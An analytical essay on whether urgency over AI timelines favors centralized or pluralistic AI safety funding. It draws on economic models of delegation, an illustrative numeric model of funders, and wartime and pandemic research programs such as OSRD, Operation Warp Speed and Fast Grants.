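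A small example suggests why central funding decisions get worse when there is less time. Suppose a research group's monthly costs lie anywhere between $100,000 and $900,000, and a busy funder can ask the group one yes-or-no question each week. After three weeks, the funder can narrow the range to a width of $100,000. After one week, the range is still $400,000 wide, and any budget the funder sets is likely to be quite wrong.

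In this model, the head still sets everyone's incentives, because delegating the power to write contracts never does better than writing them centrally. The workers then decide what to do under those incentives. The nearest equivalent in AI safety is a donor who fixes budgets and rules, then lets regrantors choose the grants. Workers should also talk to each other directly. If every message has to go through the head, the head becomes a bottleneck, as grantmakers do when every proposal needs their attention.

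These results seem to contradict Bolton and Farrell's because the two models compare different things. In Bolton and Farrell's model, nobody coordinates the independent firms, so a planner prevents a good deal of waste. In Mookherjee and Tsumagari's model, workers already have well-designed incentives when they decide for themselves. Urgency therefore gives a field a reason to set its rules centrally in advance and then avoid sending each decision back to the center.

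The model makes the demanding assumptions that the head can check all messages and output afterward and pay accordingly, and that the workers don't collude. A donor can check whether a regrantor spent the money, but judging what the grant achieved may take years. If friends fund each other's projects, the donor also can't rely on incentives to align their aims with its own.

### Grants that have to fit together

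Some grants are useful only in combination. A program that trains fifty safety researchers achieves much less if no organization has money to hire them. The need to coordinate training and hiring grants seems to favor giving one person authority over both, but it also changes what people are willing to tell each other.

*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models a company with two divisions. Each division loses money if its decision doesn't suit local conditions or doesn't fit the other division's decision. Each manager knows their own division's local conditions and cares more about that division than the other. The managers either report to headquarters, which then makes both decisions, or talk to each other and decide separately.

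Division managers tell headquarters more than they tell each other, because headquarters cares about both divisions. But they exaggerate to headquarters and to each other. As the need to coordinate grows, they exaggerate more to headquarters, because they expect it to impose a compromise and so overstate how unusual their own situation is. They also become more honest with each other, because each will suffer if their decisions clash.

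In one case, managers put 60% of the weight on their own division and 40% on the other. When coordination matters half as much as suiting local conditions, a report to headquarters leaves 2.7% of the original uncertainty (measured as variance) by the formulas, and a conversation between managers leaves 7.1%. When coordination matters five times as much, the figures are 4.8% and 5.5%. Headquarters therefore loses most of its advantage in information as coordination becomes more important, which is when its power to coordinate seemed most valuable.

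If managers put less than 17/28 (about 61%) of the weight on their own division, separate decisions are better no matter how important coordination is. Headquarters does better only when managers are more biased than that and the need for coordination is also large. Two funders who both mainly want to prevent an AI catastrophe might well be under that limit, but funders who compete for the same donors or disagree about what a good outcome would be might be over it.

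Alonso and colleagues allow only one round of messages and give neither arrangement an advantage in speed, so their model can't show how urgency affects the choice. *Coordination in centralized and decentralized systems* (Veetil, 2017) uses a simulation to compare speed. Numbered agents start in random order and have to line up from lowest to highest. In the centralized version, every agent reports a number to a coordinator, who arranges the whole line in one step. In the decentralized version, neighbors compare numbers and swap places, for up to 1,000 steps.

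The coordinator was faster, but the neighbors coped better with wrong reports. An agent who gives the coordinator a wrong number takes another agent's place, so both end up in the wrong place. A wrong swap between neighbors does less damage, and they can undo it later.

Whether decentralized funding is also slow depends on how much the grants have to be coordinated with each other. A regrantor can pay for a student's summer of research without knowing what any other regrantor has funded. A Commons round, in which donors adjust to each other until all of them approve, is more like Veetil's line.

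### A comparison with numbers

None of these models covers the main uncertainty in AI safety, which is what will work. The model below does, but it is only an illustration with invented numbers.

In this model, there are two research directions, and only one is useful. The field spends the same amount each month, called a "budget-month." The value of the research is the square root of the number of budget-months spent on the useful direction. Four budget-months produce a value of 2 and sixteen produce 4, so each additional budget-month adds less value than the one before. After 18 months, everyone learns which direction is useful and moves all the remaining money to it.

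A single funder takes one month to decide, leaving 23 of the 24 remaining months. It puts everything into one direction and has a 60% chance of choosing correctly. If it is right, the value is √23, or about 4.80. If it is wrong, only the five months after the correction count, and the value is √5, or about 2.24. The average is 0.6 × 4.80 + 0.4 × 2.24 = 3.77.

The alternative is many funders who judge independently, each with the same 60% chance of being right. Together they put about 60% of the money into the useful direction. If they take one month to decide, the useful direction gets 0.6 × 18 + 5 = 15.8 budget-months. If they take six months, it gets 10.8.

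| Arrangement | Value with 24 months left | Value with 120 months left |
|---|---|---|
| One funder, deciding in 1 month | 3.77 | 10.57 |
| Several funders, deciding in 6 months | 3.29 | 10.33 |
| Several funders, deciding in 1 month | 3.97 | 10.57 |

Short timelines strengthen the case for a single funder when the alternative is a six-month process. The single funder's advantage is 2% with ten years left and 15% with two. Even a funder who decided by coin toss after one month would do better than the six-month process in both cases. Such a funder is close to Bolton and Farrell's uninformed planner.

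When the group's funders are as fast as the single funder, short timelines instead weaken the case for a single funder. The group and the single funder are practically tied with ten years left, but the group does 5% better with two. To match the group, the single funder would have to be right 61% of the time with ten years left and 68% with two, because a wrong choice is harder to recover from when there is less time.

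Several funders can also be a little slower than one and still do as well, and they can be slower still when less time remains. They break even with the single funder at a decision time of about 1.2 months when ten years remain and 2.6 months when two years remain. If the single funder takes two months and the group takes three and a half, close to the actual times for Coefficient Giving's quicker standard grants and a Commons round, the single funder is slightly ahead with ten years left and the group is slightly ahead with two. These gaps are so small that a modest difference in judgment would outweigh them.

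The slow group's six-month process can also do better. With 18 months left, a single funder who chooses wrongly never has time to change direction. The single funder's average value is 2.47, compared with 2.68 for the slow group. Shortening the time left therefore favors the fast single funder until there is no longer time to correct a mistake, and then the advantage can switch to the slow group.

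A field can get most of the benefit of having many funders from just a few. With two years left and one-month decisions, one funder averages 3.77, while two independent funders with equal budgets average 3.88, three average 3.92 and five average 3.94. The second funder adds about half of the possible gain, and a third raises the total to about 70%. AI safety already has roughly the equivalent of three equal funders, but the calculation assumes their judgments are independent. If all three follow the same advice, the average falls back to 3.77.

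### What changes the answer

The advantage of fast pluralism depends on the square root, which makes each extra budget-month on the useful direction worth less than the one before. If every budget-month there were worth the same, the single funder would average 0.6 × 23 + 0.4 × 5 = 15.8, the same as the fast group. The group would still be safer, but average results would differ between arrangements only because of delay, so a donor who doesn't mind the risk would choose the fastest process.

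Using the square root means assuming that even a little money in a direction produces something valuable, but some projects produce nothing until they reach a certain size. Suppose success requires 16 budget-months on the useful direction. With two years left, the single funder succeeds if it chooses correctly, which happens 60% of the time, while the fast group reaches only 15.8 budget-months and never succeeds. With ten years left, both always succeed because there is enough time to move the money to the useful direction. If Resolution is right that its research needs a large organization, short timelines are a reason to concentrate the money.

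That result depends on a very small difference. If success needed 15 budget-months instead of 16, the fast group would always succeed and the single funder would still fail 40% of the time. A funder needs a fairly good estimate of how large the project has to be to use this argument for concentrating money. Several funders can also agree to put their money into one large project, though agreeing takes time.

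A single funder can match fast pluralism exactly by getting the same 60% of its money to the useful direction, for example by letting many staff members with independent judgments each allocate a share. It can't do this if it relies on one judgment. If that judgment gives one direction a 60% chance of being useful, the funder does best by putting about 80% of its money there and 20% into the other, which raises its average only from 3.77 to 3.82.

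The single funder would do better to consult five independent advisers. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 68% of the time, which is just enough to match the fast group with two years left, as long as consulting them takes no extra time. So the benefit comes more from independent judgments than from separate budgets. Separate budgets help when the person in charge would otherwise ignore the advice or choose advisers who already agree.

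The model also assumes that all funders have the same ability. If one funder is right 75% of the time and the others 60%, the better funder should decide, at least if people can tell who it is. The model leaves out projects that make the world worse, too. In *Multiregulation and Development*, a work on regulation in poorer countries, Laffont (2013) suggests that questions that can threaten society favor centralization, while weak decision-making and projects with great potential and little downside favor decentralization. On that view, it makes sense to let many people fund small research projects but to be stricter about a political campaign that could turn a party against AI safety.

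### Hedging and exploration

Besides hedging, funders may also back several approaches as a way to explore, which means trying an uncertain approach to learn whether it deserves more money. A hedge can help even if the funder learns nothing before time runs out, but exploration is useful only if there is time left to act on what the funder learns.

Suppose a reliable approach produces 0.5 units of value per period. An untried one has a 30% chance of producing 0.9 and otherwise produces 0.1. The untried approach averages 0.34, so it is the worse choice for a single period. But trying it for one period reveals how much it produces, and the funder can then keep the better approach. After the trial, the average value per period is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62.

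With two periods left, trying the new approach yields 0.34 + 0.62 = 0.96, less than the 1.00 from staying with the reliable one. With three periods left, it yields 1.58 against 1.50, and with ten it yields 5.92 against 5.00. Trying the new approach is better only with three or more periods left, and its advantage grows with the number of periods left.

Whether a trial is worthwhile therefore depends on the length of a period. If six months are enough to tell whether an approach works, a trial is worthwhile with a year and a half left, but if it takes eighteen months, the funder needs four and a half years, almost all of the five that count as "short". A funder with short timelines should give up slow experiments before quick ones.

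Small trials also help. If a tenth of the budget is enough to learn whether the new approach works, the first period yields 0.484 instead of 0.34, and exploring is worthwhile with only two periods left. Regrants of a few thousand dollars can serve as these trials if a small project's results show how a larger one would do.

Exploration is harder to organize with many funders because all of them can use the results but only one pays for the trial. With three periods left, a funder who spends its budget on the trial gets 1.58 per unit of money, while one who waits for another to run it gets 0.5 + 0.62 + 0.62 = 1.74. Each would rather wait, much like Bolton and Farrell's high-cost firms. If they all wait one period, the trial is no longer worthwhile for any of them alone, because only two periods remain.

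A single large funder doesn't have this problem, because it gets the full benefit of what it learns. Ten separate funders can solve it by each paying a tenth of the trial's cost. With two periods left, each then gets about 1.10 per unit of money instead of 1.00, but only if they agree before another period passes.

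## Urgent research funding in war and pandemic

When ten funders are each waiting for another to run a trial, a single authority with the power to order it would save time. Governments have set up such authorities in emergencies, and the results are better evidence than invented numbers. The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) directed civilian research during the Second World War, including the early work on the atomic bomb. In 2020, the US government's Operation Warp Speed paid for COVID-19 vaccines, while Fast Grants, a private program, gave scientists emergency funding.

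| Program | Who decided | Speed | Approaches | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSRD, 1940–46 | Its director, advised by committees of scientists | Could review a project within a week | More than 2,500 contracts on dozens of problems | Radar systems, mass-produced penicillin |
| Bomb material, 1941–45 | President Roosevelt and OSRD's director, then the Army | About three and a half years from all-out effort to first test | Five production methods, later three | Atomic bomb |
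| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | Health officials, military officers and executives | About eight months from announcement to first authorized vaccine | Six publicly named vaccines | Three vaccines authorized in the US by spring 2021 |
| Fast Grants, 2020 | The founders and 20 reviewers | 48 hours at first, later up to two weeks | More than 260 grants | Faster work on testing and tracking the virus |

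### How OSRD decided

In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush brought Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a committee of scientists to work on weapons. Roosevelt approved it, and the committee first met less than three weeks later. In 1941 he expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered military medicine, and put Bush in charge.

*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how OSRD started a weapons project. Specialists in one of its sections turned an idea into a short plan with possible contractors, a cost and a duration. A committee voted on the plans every week, and Bush made the final decision. He could also approve urgent requests immediately. OSRD then sent a letter of intent, so most contractors began work weeks or months before signing a contract.

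Bush made the final decisions, but he mostly chose among other people's ideas. He later wrote that most of the worthwhile programs came from the sections, where specialists met officers who knew the problem in the field. In medicine, more than thirty committees with hundreds of researchers graded the proposals, and OSRD usually followed their advice. OSRD was a single funder with one final decision-maker, but it drew on the judgment of far more people than a small foundation does.

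Preparation explains some of the speed. In the summer of 1940 the committee surveyed universities about their staff, facilities and current research, so it often knew who could do a job before the need for it arose. An AI safety funder could run a similar survey before an emergency, which would shorten the investigation without lowering its quality.

OSRD concentrated its money on a few institutions, and MIT and Caltech together received about 40% of it. By the measure used earlier for AI safety's funders, the spending was as concentrated as if about eleven contractors had split it equally. OSRD preferred places that needed the fewest new people and buildings, because they could start soonest. Senator Harley Kilgore complained that OSRD relied on elite institutions its leaders already knew and so missed useful ideas.

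Some of this concentration suited the problem. A radar set has many parts that must work together, and most radar research took place in one MIT laboratory, which grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000. OSRD's weapons committee decided that dividing the work among several universities would make it less efficient. Researchers looking for malaria drugs could test compounds separately, so OSRD spread that work widely.

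### Five ways to make bomb material

The committee's leaders disagreed about whether atomic research deserved much of a wartime budget. They asked a group of physicists who weren't deeply involved in the field to review it, and the group recommended a much stronger effort. Bush later ranked the bomb above advanced rockets because it was more likely to be ready before the war ended. A funder with short AI timelines would likewise choose projects by the time left.

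A bomb needed either uranium-235, which is hard to separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, which can be made from uranium in a reactor. OSRD pursued three ways of separating uranium (centrifuges, gaseous diffusion and electromagnets) and two kinds of reactor, one using graphite and the other heavy water. Each had serious supporters, and in May 1942 nobody could tell which would work on a large scale, so the program's leaders proposed building pilot plants for all five.

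The program had abandoned centrifuges by the spring of 1943, and it dropped heavy water soon after. In May 1943, OSRD handed its research to the Army's Manhattan Project, which continued with the other three methods and tested a bomb in July 1945. A director who had picked one of the five methods at random in May 1942 would have had a 40% chance of choosing one that the program dropped about a year later.

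The effort could easily have looked hopeless before it succeeded. In December 1942 the Chicago team produced the first controlled chain reaction, but its reactor would have had to run for 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb. The government was already preparing to produce plutonium in quantity, because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first and it could afford a plant that might prove useless.

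Research was also cheap enough to allow several attempts. OSRD's atomic contracts totaled $19 million, less than the $28 million it had spent on radar by April 1943. The Army paid to build the plants, which cost far more. Private funders can copy the cheap stage more easily than the expensive one. They might support five small alignment teams, but they couldn't fund five $160 million organizations like Resolution before seeing any results.

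### The favorite that failed

OSRD's work on penicillin shows what can happen when experts agree on the wrong approach. Britain had discovered the drug but couldn't make enough of it. American researchers could try to get more from the mold, or they could work out the molecule's structure and make it in a laboratory. Bush and others thought synthesis was the best way to get large quantities, and some scientists promised results within months.

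Efforts to synthesize penicillin failed during the war, while production from mold rose from 117.5 billion units a month in June 1944 to nearly 650 billion a year later. One patient needed about a million units, so the later output was enough to treat roughly 650,000 people a month. If OSRD had supported only synthesis, the approach its leaders favored, many of those patients would have gone without.

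Trying both methods also reportedly made companies hesitate to build plants for growing mold, because a successful synthetic drug would have made the plants worthless. A funder who backs several approaches may therefore slow down the best one if others have to invest in it before they know which will succeed. Similarly, an AI company could delay adopting a safety method because funders were openly paying for a cheaper replacement.

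The malaria program pursued many more options, but its best discovery came too late for the war. Japan had cut off nearly all of America's supply of quinine, the usual treatment, so OSRD supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in humans. One of them, chloroquine, became a very important drug after the war. The troops instead took atabrine, an existing drug that they disliked because of its side effects. After researchers established in 1943 that it was safe and effective, the Army used it widely, and malaria fell sharply in 1944. This suggests that when time is short, testing an available option well can be more useful than searching for a better one.

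The urgency also led OSRD to accept experiments it should have refused. Some of its medical contractors tested treatments on prisoners and people in institutions. Soldiers benefited from better treatment, but the risk fell on people who often had little freedom to say no.

The United States had a central authority for wartime research, OSRD, but the country also benefited greatly from work that others had chosen to fund. British scientists had purified penicillin, and in 1940 a British mission brought over the cavity magnetron, which made the American radar program possible.

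### Operation Warp Speed

In February 2020 a White House adviser called for a Manhattan Project for vaccines that would develop several candidates at once. Operation Warp Speed, announced that April, largely followed this plan. Its leaders looked for vaccines that could enter trials in 2020 and that companies could quickly manufacture on a large scale. The six publicly named vaccines used three technologies. The government also paid for factories and doses before the trials finished, knowing that some of the money might be wasted.

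American regulators authorized the first two Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020 and a third by the following spring. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years. Both December vaccines used messenger RNA, which had never before produced an approved vaccine. A more cautious program that could fund only one candidate might well have chosen a more familiar technology.

Pfizer, which worked with BioNTech to make one of the two vaccines, took no research money from Warp Speed. The government promised to buy the vaccine if it worked. That left the scientific decisions to the company and still gave it a strong reason to hurry. AI safety funders could make similar promises for results that are easy to check, such as a working security tool. A contract to pay for "solving alignment" would be much harder to write, because the buyer couldn't easily tell whether the seller had delivered.

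There is also evidence that companies would have chosen badly without government intervention. In a race, a company may prefer a partial solution that it can finish first, and each partial solution shrinks the remaining market for anyone working on a better one. The working paper *Crises and the Direction of Innovation* (2021) estimates that this effect substantially distorted early COVID-19 research away from vaccines. It proposes remedies including advance purchase commitments, targeted subsidies and permission for competitors to do research together. These remedies require someone to act for the whole field, but they don't require a central office to choose the scientific methods.

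Warp Speed hedged well among vaccines, but it did little for patients who fell ill before a vaccine arrived. Outside the vaccine program, coordination was poor. Researchers ran many trials of a single drug, hydroxychloroquine, even though trials were competing for a limited supply of patients. Gross and Sampat think the country would have benefited from an agency like OSRD that watched the whole range of problems, including tests, treatments and hospital care. They also argue, in *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (2023), that OSRD as a whole is a better model for some problems than the Manhattan Project.

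The economists Pierre Azoulay and Benjamin Jones proposed spreading government money across as many as 10,000 independent efforts, according to Kellogg Insight, a business school magazine. Hundreds of trials of the same drug wouldn't count as independent efforts.

### Fast Grants

Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu started Fast Grants because leading virologists were still waiting to hear whether they could use their existing funding for COVID-19. They wrote in Future, an online magazine, in 2021 that the program launched about ten days after they had the idea. Scientists could apply in under half an hour and were supposed to get a decision within 48 hours. The first recipients did, but later grants took up to two weeks, often because reviewers wanted to examine earlier results. By the founders' account, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research,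 typically takes 200 to 600 days.

The founders had expected a few hundred applications but received 4,000 serious ones in the first week and more than 6,000 overall. They raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants, so roughly 4% of applicants succeeded. Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, assessed the applications. At least three read each application that received money, but one or two enthusiastic reviewers could be enough, much as one strong supporter can be at SFF.

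Each reviewer spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours on the program. That comes to four to eight minutes of reviewing time per application, even less than SFF's recommenders would have had at 30 hours each. This was more reasonable than it sounds, because strict rules let reviewers reject many proposals without studying the science closely. Applicants had to run their own laboratories or research programs and already be working on COVID-19. Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* adds that grants ranged from $10,000 to $500,000 and that the work had to be able to help within six months.

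The same rules would be harder to use in AI safety. A funder could quickly assess a well-known researcher who needs more computing power, but the rules would exclude most people entering the field. Even at Fast Grants, a large share of the money went to scientists at top-twenty universities, although reviewers gave no formal credit for prestige. The founders had expected these scientists to have other funding and were surprised by how many had little or none.

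The results are encouraging but uncertain. In a survey of 81 recipients, 64% said their work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant sped it up by a few months. Recipients have reasons to speak well of the program, though, and nobody surveyed a comparable group of rejected applicants. The founders thought most recipients might eventually have found the money elsewhere. Their best guess was that some important work happened about six months sooner, and they said the program didn't affect when vaccines arrived.

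Some grants had visible benefits. A team at Yale showed that saliva tests could work as well as nasal swabs, which were then in short supply. The program also supported laboratories that tracked new variants and helped raise American sequencing of the virus roughly sixfold around the start of 2021. InfluenceWatch, a website critical of many donors, cites press reports that several scientists doubted whether such hasty review could produce well-designed studies. Their concern is reasonable, though slow review doesn't guarantee good design either.

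Quick funding couldn't overcome delays elsewhere. Fast Grants paid for trials of existing drugs, but very few of those in the US went ahead, usually because university ethics boards and other offices were slow to approve them. In AI safety, a team that gets a grant in two days may still wait months for a visa, an office or access to a company's models. A funder in a hurry should find out which delay is longest before changing who approves grants.

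Fast Grants, which a small group ran, gave scientists an extra source of money when their main funder, the NIH, was slow. It could help only because they were free to take money from someone else. This weakens the argument of people who sometimes cite it as a reason to let a few confident donors take charge.

### Who takes control in a crisis

Scholars of public administration have long argued that decisions move toward the center in a crisis. *Crisis Decision-Making* ('t Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin, 1993) reconsiders this idea by looking at small groups, central government intervention and official emergency doctrines. Even if governments usually centralize, that doesn't mean they should. Leaders may take control because they expect to be blamed for the outcome, whether or not they know enough to decide well.

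Who ends up in control also matters. The threat-rigidity thesis, from organizational research, holds that fewer people control a group when it faces a crisis, and that those with power come to dominate its decisions. *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* (Xue, 2022) contrasts teams in which the leader has most of the power with teams in which an expert does. A foundation that sends every urgent grant to its chief executive is centralizing around a leader. If it instead lets one technical specialist approve alignment grants, one person still decides, but may draw on much more relevant knowledge.

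ICMA, an association of local government managers, discusses a study of how centralizing decisions in US city governments affects information, coordination and the use of time. OSRD did fairly well on all three. Its specialists supplied information, its committees met weekly, and Bush could settle disputes when two divisions wanted the same project. Merely removing people from an approval process saves time, but it may leave the remaining person with less information.

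In the wartime and pandemic programs, a central authority usually pursued several approaches at once. Bush could start work on five atomic methods without persuading five separate donors, and Warp Speed could order several vaccines. Radar was an exception, with most of the work done in one laboratory. Gross and Sampat suggest this was because the basic science of radar was well known, so engineers could improve one design step by step, whereas nobody knew which atomic method would work. Alignment research is closer to the atomic problem, so a funder with broad authority has reason to support competing ideas.

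### When one bet fails

The American response to COVID-19 also included a concentrated bet that went badly. In February 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, sent state laboratories a test with a faulty component. Federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of that month. The CDC had experts, authority and a good reason to hurry, but the country had no second test that it could use immediately when the first one failed.

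Unlike a regulator, an AI safety funder can't forbid other people's projects. But if it controls most of the money, its refusal to fund a project that no one else can afford may have nearly the same effect. The CDC's mistake became obvious within days because laboratories could see that the test wasn't working, whereas funders could support a mistaken theory of alignment for years before anyone had comparable proof that it was wrong.

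This difference in feedback is the main reason to be careful with the historical examples. The radar laboratory was testing equipment on the roofs of MIT buildings about two months after it opened. Doctors could see whether penicillin cured an infection, and vaccine trials compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people. A central authority can tolerate more mistakes if it finds them this quickly. Some AI safety work, such as attempts to break a model's safeguards, also gets fast results, but success on today's models may not carry over to much more capable ones.

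OSRD often wrote contracts for about six months so that it could change its mind, with an informal promise to extend them if the work went well. Contracts this short would be a useful check on Coefficient Giving's two- and three-year commitments, but they would be hard on grantees. MIT could keep its professors if a contract ended, while a new AI safety group might have to dismiss its entire staff. Longer grants with agreed points for changing direction would preserve some of OSRD's flexibility and give researchers more job security.

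OSRD spent more than $9 billion in 2022 prices over six budget years. That is about $1.5 billion a year, comparable to the $1.85 billion that the AI safety funders listed earlier expect to give in 2026. But OSRD also had the military's backing. By 1945 the armed forces had bought more than $3 billion of radar equipment at wartime prices, several times what OSRD spent on all its research. Wartime work also attracted scientists on a scale that no foundation could match. By October 1941, before the US had entered the war, OSRD projects already involved 78% of the country's top physicists. AI safety funders have to compete for researchers with companies that can pay far more.

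People also tend to remember OSRD's successes more than its failures. Those who want a new Manhattan Project rarely ask for a new synthetic penicillin program, which OSRD also ran but which failed. Much of the evidence about OSRD's speed and good judgment comes from people who worked there, and Gross and Sampat warn that some of them had policies to promote. There was also no second American research agency working under a different system during the war, so it's hard to tell how much OSRD's structure contributed and how much came from money, talent and national unity.

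Finally, OSRD was temporary. Gross and Sampat think it's easier to build support for emergency research programs partly because a successful program ends with the crisis. The end of the war set a natural limit on Bush's unusual authority, but a forecast of transformative AI within five years sets no such limit. If the forecast is wrong, a funder who took charge in 2026 could still be in charge in 2040.

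## Uncertain timelines and funding structures that last

Even people known for short timelines leave a lot of room for being wrong. *Broad Timelines* (Ord 2026) breaks down Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive during the current term. He put 35% on the next term, 13% on the one after and 24% on later ones, so he gave a 37% chance that it arrives after January 2033. Ord, a philosopher, puts only about 20% on transformative AI within five years.

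A funder with beliefs like these has to choose one funding structure for several possible futures.

### Weighing the scenarios

The usual method is to multiply each scenario's probability by its leverage, meaning how much a grant can change the outcome if that scenario comes true. To compare funding structures, the funder also has to estimate how much better or worse each structure would make the grants in each scenario.

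Take one scenario with two years left and another with ten. In the earlier model of two research directions, a single funder who decided in a month did 15% better than a six-month pluralistic process when two years were left. Assume that with ten years left the same funder's dominance makes grants 10% worse, because its mistakes have had time to spread through the field. (The 10% is invented.) Centralized funding is then the better choice if

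0.15 × P × L > 0.10 × (1 − P)

where P is the probability of the two-year scenario and L is the leverage of a grant in it, relative to the ten-year scenario.

| Leverage with two years left, relative to ten | Probability at which centralized funding breaks even |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds as much | 50% |
| The same | 40% |
| Twice as much | 25% |
| Three times as much | 18% |

The current presidential term has a little over two years left. With Kokotajlo's 28%, centralized funding would be worthwhile only if a grant had at least 1.7 times as much leverage in the short scenario as in the long one. If the alternative is a pluralistic process that also decides in a month, centralized funding does worse in both scenarios, so how we weight them doesn't matter.

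### Forethought's three scenarios

In their Forethought note, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor ask whether short timelines have more leverage than longer ones. They compare worlds in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds transformative AI, in a world much like the present one. AI safety donors are rich from their investments in AI companies but don't have time to spend most of the money. By 2035, governments and businesses have had years to get used to AI, and there is a substantial chance that China leads. By 2045, China and the US are about equally likely to lead. The AI safety community has had two more decades to learn and save, but it may have few good ways to spend the money if the field is crowded or the important work has moved to China.

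Several things raise the value of work on the 2027 scenario. The risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, is probably higher, so there is more to reduce. Fewer other people will have started working on it, and AI safety researchers currently have close ties to the leading companies. But preventing a takeover achieves less if the future goes badly for other reasons. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how likely the future is to go very well if AI doesn't take over. Each of Taylor's probabilities in the table assumes that everything in the rows above it has gone well.

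| Taylor's estimates, assuming no AI takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Enough people with good values have influence | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| No major failure in developing those values or reconciling them with others | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| All of these together | 21% | 27% | 16% |

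Forethought gives 14% for the last total, but Taylor's inputs multiply to 16%. MacAskill's totals are much lower, at 4.4%, 6.8% and 4.3%, mainly because he thinks fewer people's values would be good enough. Both give 2035 the highest total. The 2027 estimate is lower mainly because a tiny group might seize power, and the 2045 estimate is lower mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence.

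On these numbers, a future without AI takeover is worth 29% to 54% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now meet that condition, but is less convinced that funders do. Slower progress would give funders more time to spend their money, and might include a period when they could pay for AI systems to do safety research. Funders could then buy as much of this work as they could afford, without recruiting or training anyone.

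Forethought advises funders who want to prevent a takeover to focus on scenarios closer to 2035. It tentatively recommends longer timelines, such as 2045, for work on improving the future if there is no takeover.

The numbers are guesses, and the note acknowledges that estimates made on a different day could easily have put 2027 first. The advice to funders also depends on how much money they have. A donor with $5 million can probably find good uses for all of it this year, while a funder with billions can't. This weakens the argument that urgency justifies giving control to the largest funders, because they have the least reason to concentrate on the shortest timelines.

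### The case for extra weight on early AI

The opposite view is that early scenarios deserve more weight than their probability suggests, because only people working today can do anything about them. Cotton-Barratt (2015) modeled this argument in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done. Each doubling of the work then adds the same amount to the chance of success, so an extra year of research helps most if AI comes early, when less total work will have been done.

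He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, using guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median guess was that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI. But they thought work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem, and that the later problem would eventually receive ten times as much work. On these guesses, extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3).

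A second model assumed that work done now attracts more work later. Its result therefore depended on how much work each problem had already received, and the median guess was that later AI had received three times as much. This gave 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which made work on later AI about one and a half times as valuable. The guesses varied a lot, with those for the factor of ten in the first model ranging from 1.4 to 30.

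Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic assumption also suggests that if early AI has a 25% chance and success matters equally whether AI comes early or late, a field with 100 units of money should spend 25 on the early scenario and 75 on the later one. If other funders have already put 60 units into the later scenario, a funder with the remaining 40 should spend 25 of them, or 63%, on early AI. But if others have already spent 25 units on early AI, this funder should spend none of its money on it.

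So the extra weight depends on what everyone else is doing, and people disagree about that. Ord thinks AI safety professionals already hedge strongly against early AI and may even be betting on it, though he admits the full portfolio is hard to know. One commenter on his essay countered that many people research problems other than alignment as if there will be plenty of time to solve them. Another gave a 50% chance of full automation of AI research within five years and thought most people should focus on short timelines. Delaney leans the same way in *What timelines to act on* and suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's forecast, which would be around early 2029 for Kokotajlo and some time after 2031 for Ord.

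The second commenter also expected work aimed at short timelines to transfer well if AI arrives later. This is plausible for research, since a security tool built in a hurry in 2027 may still be useful in 2035, but it is much less clear for a funding structure chosen in a hurry.

### What outlasts the emergency

If funding stays slow and pluralistic and AI arrives in two years, the field permanently loses a few months of work. If funding becomes centralized and AI arrives in fifteen years, the field can correct the mistake, but this gets harder every year as students choose research topics that the main funder pays for, founders build organizations to suit it, and experienced grantmakers take jobs there instead of starting something else.

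Centralized funding doesn't have to neglect slow projects, but a funder who gained control because time was short will find them hard to justify. Ord thinks neglecting them would often be a mistake. A book takes about five years to have much effect, but a 20% chance that AI arrives first lowers its expected value by only a fifth. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time after allowing for early AI. Even a slow project with a 60% chance of coming too late is the better choice if it would do three times as much good as the best quick alternative.

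In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. He still wanted governments to build institutions and negotiate treaties that might take many years, while hedging against its early arrival.

A field can also lose its reputation. Cotton-Barratt warned that too much confident work on early AI could look silly if AI failed to arrive on schedule, which would make it harder to get attention for the later risk. Ord expects some of this to happen in 2027, because many news outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a precise prediction. If several funders had publicly planned for different dates, some would keep their credibility, whereas a single dominant funder that planned for the wrong date could damage the credibility of the whole field.

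Coefficient Giving shows how long a funding structure can last. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Dustin Moskovitz chose not to hire their own foundation staff. Instead, they worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to create a separate project that became Coefficient Giving. More than a decade later, it directs over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety.

### One funder's forecast

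A funder that large can shift the field's spending by acting on its own forecast of AI timelines. If Coefficient Giving moved 20% of its AI safety budget from slow projects to quick ones, about 11% of the field's money would move. The same decision by a funder with 2% of the field's money would move 0.4%.

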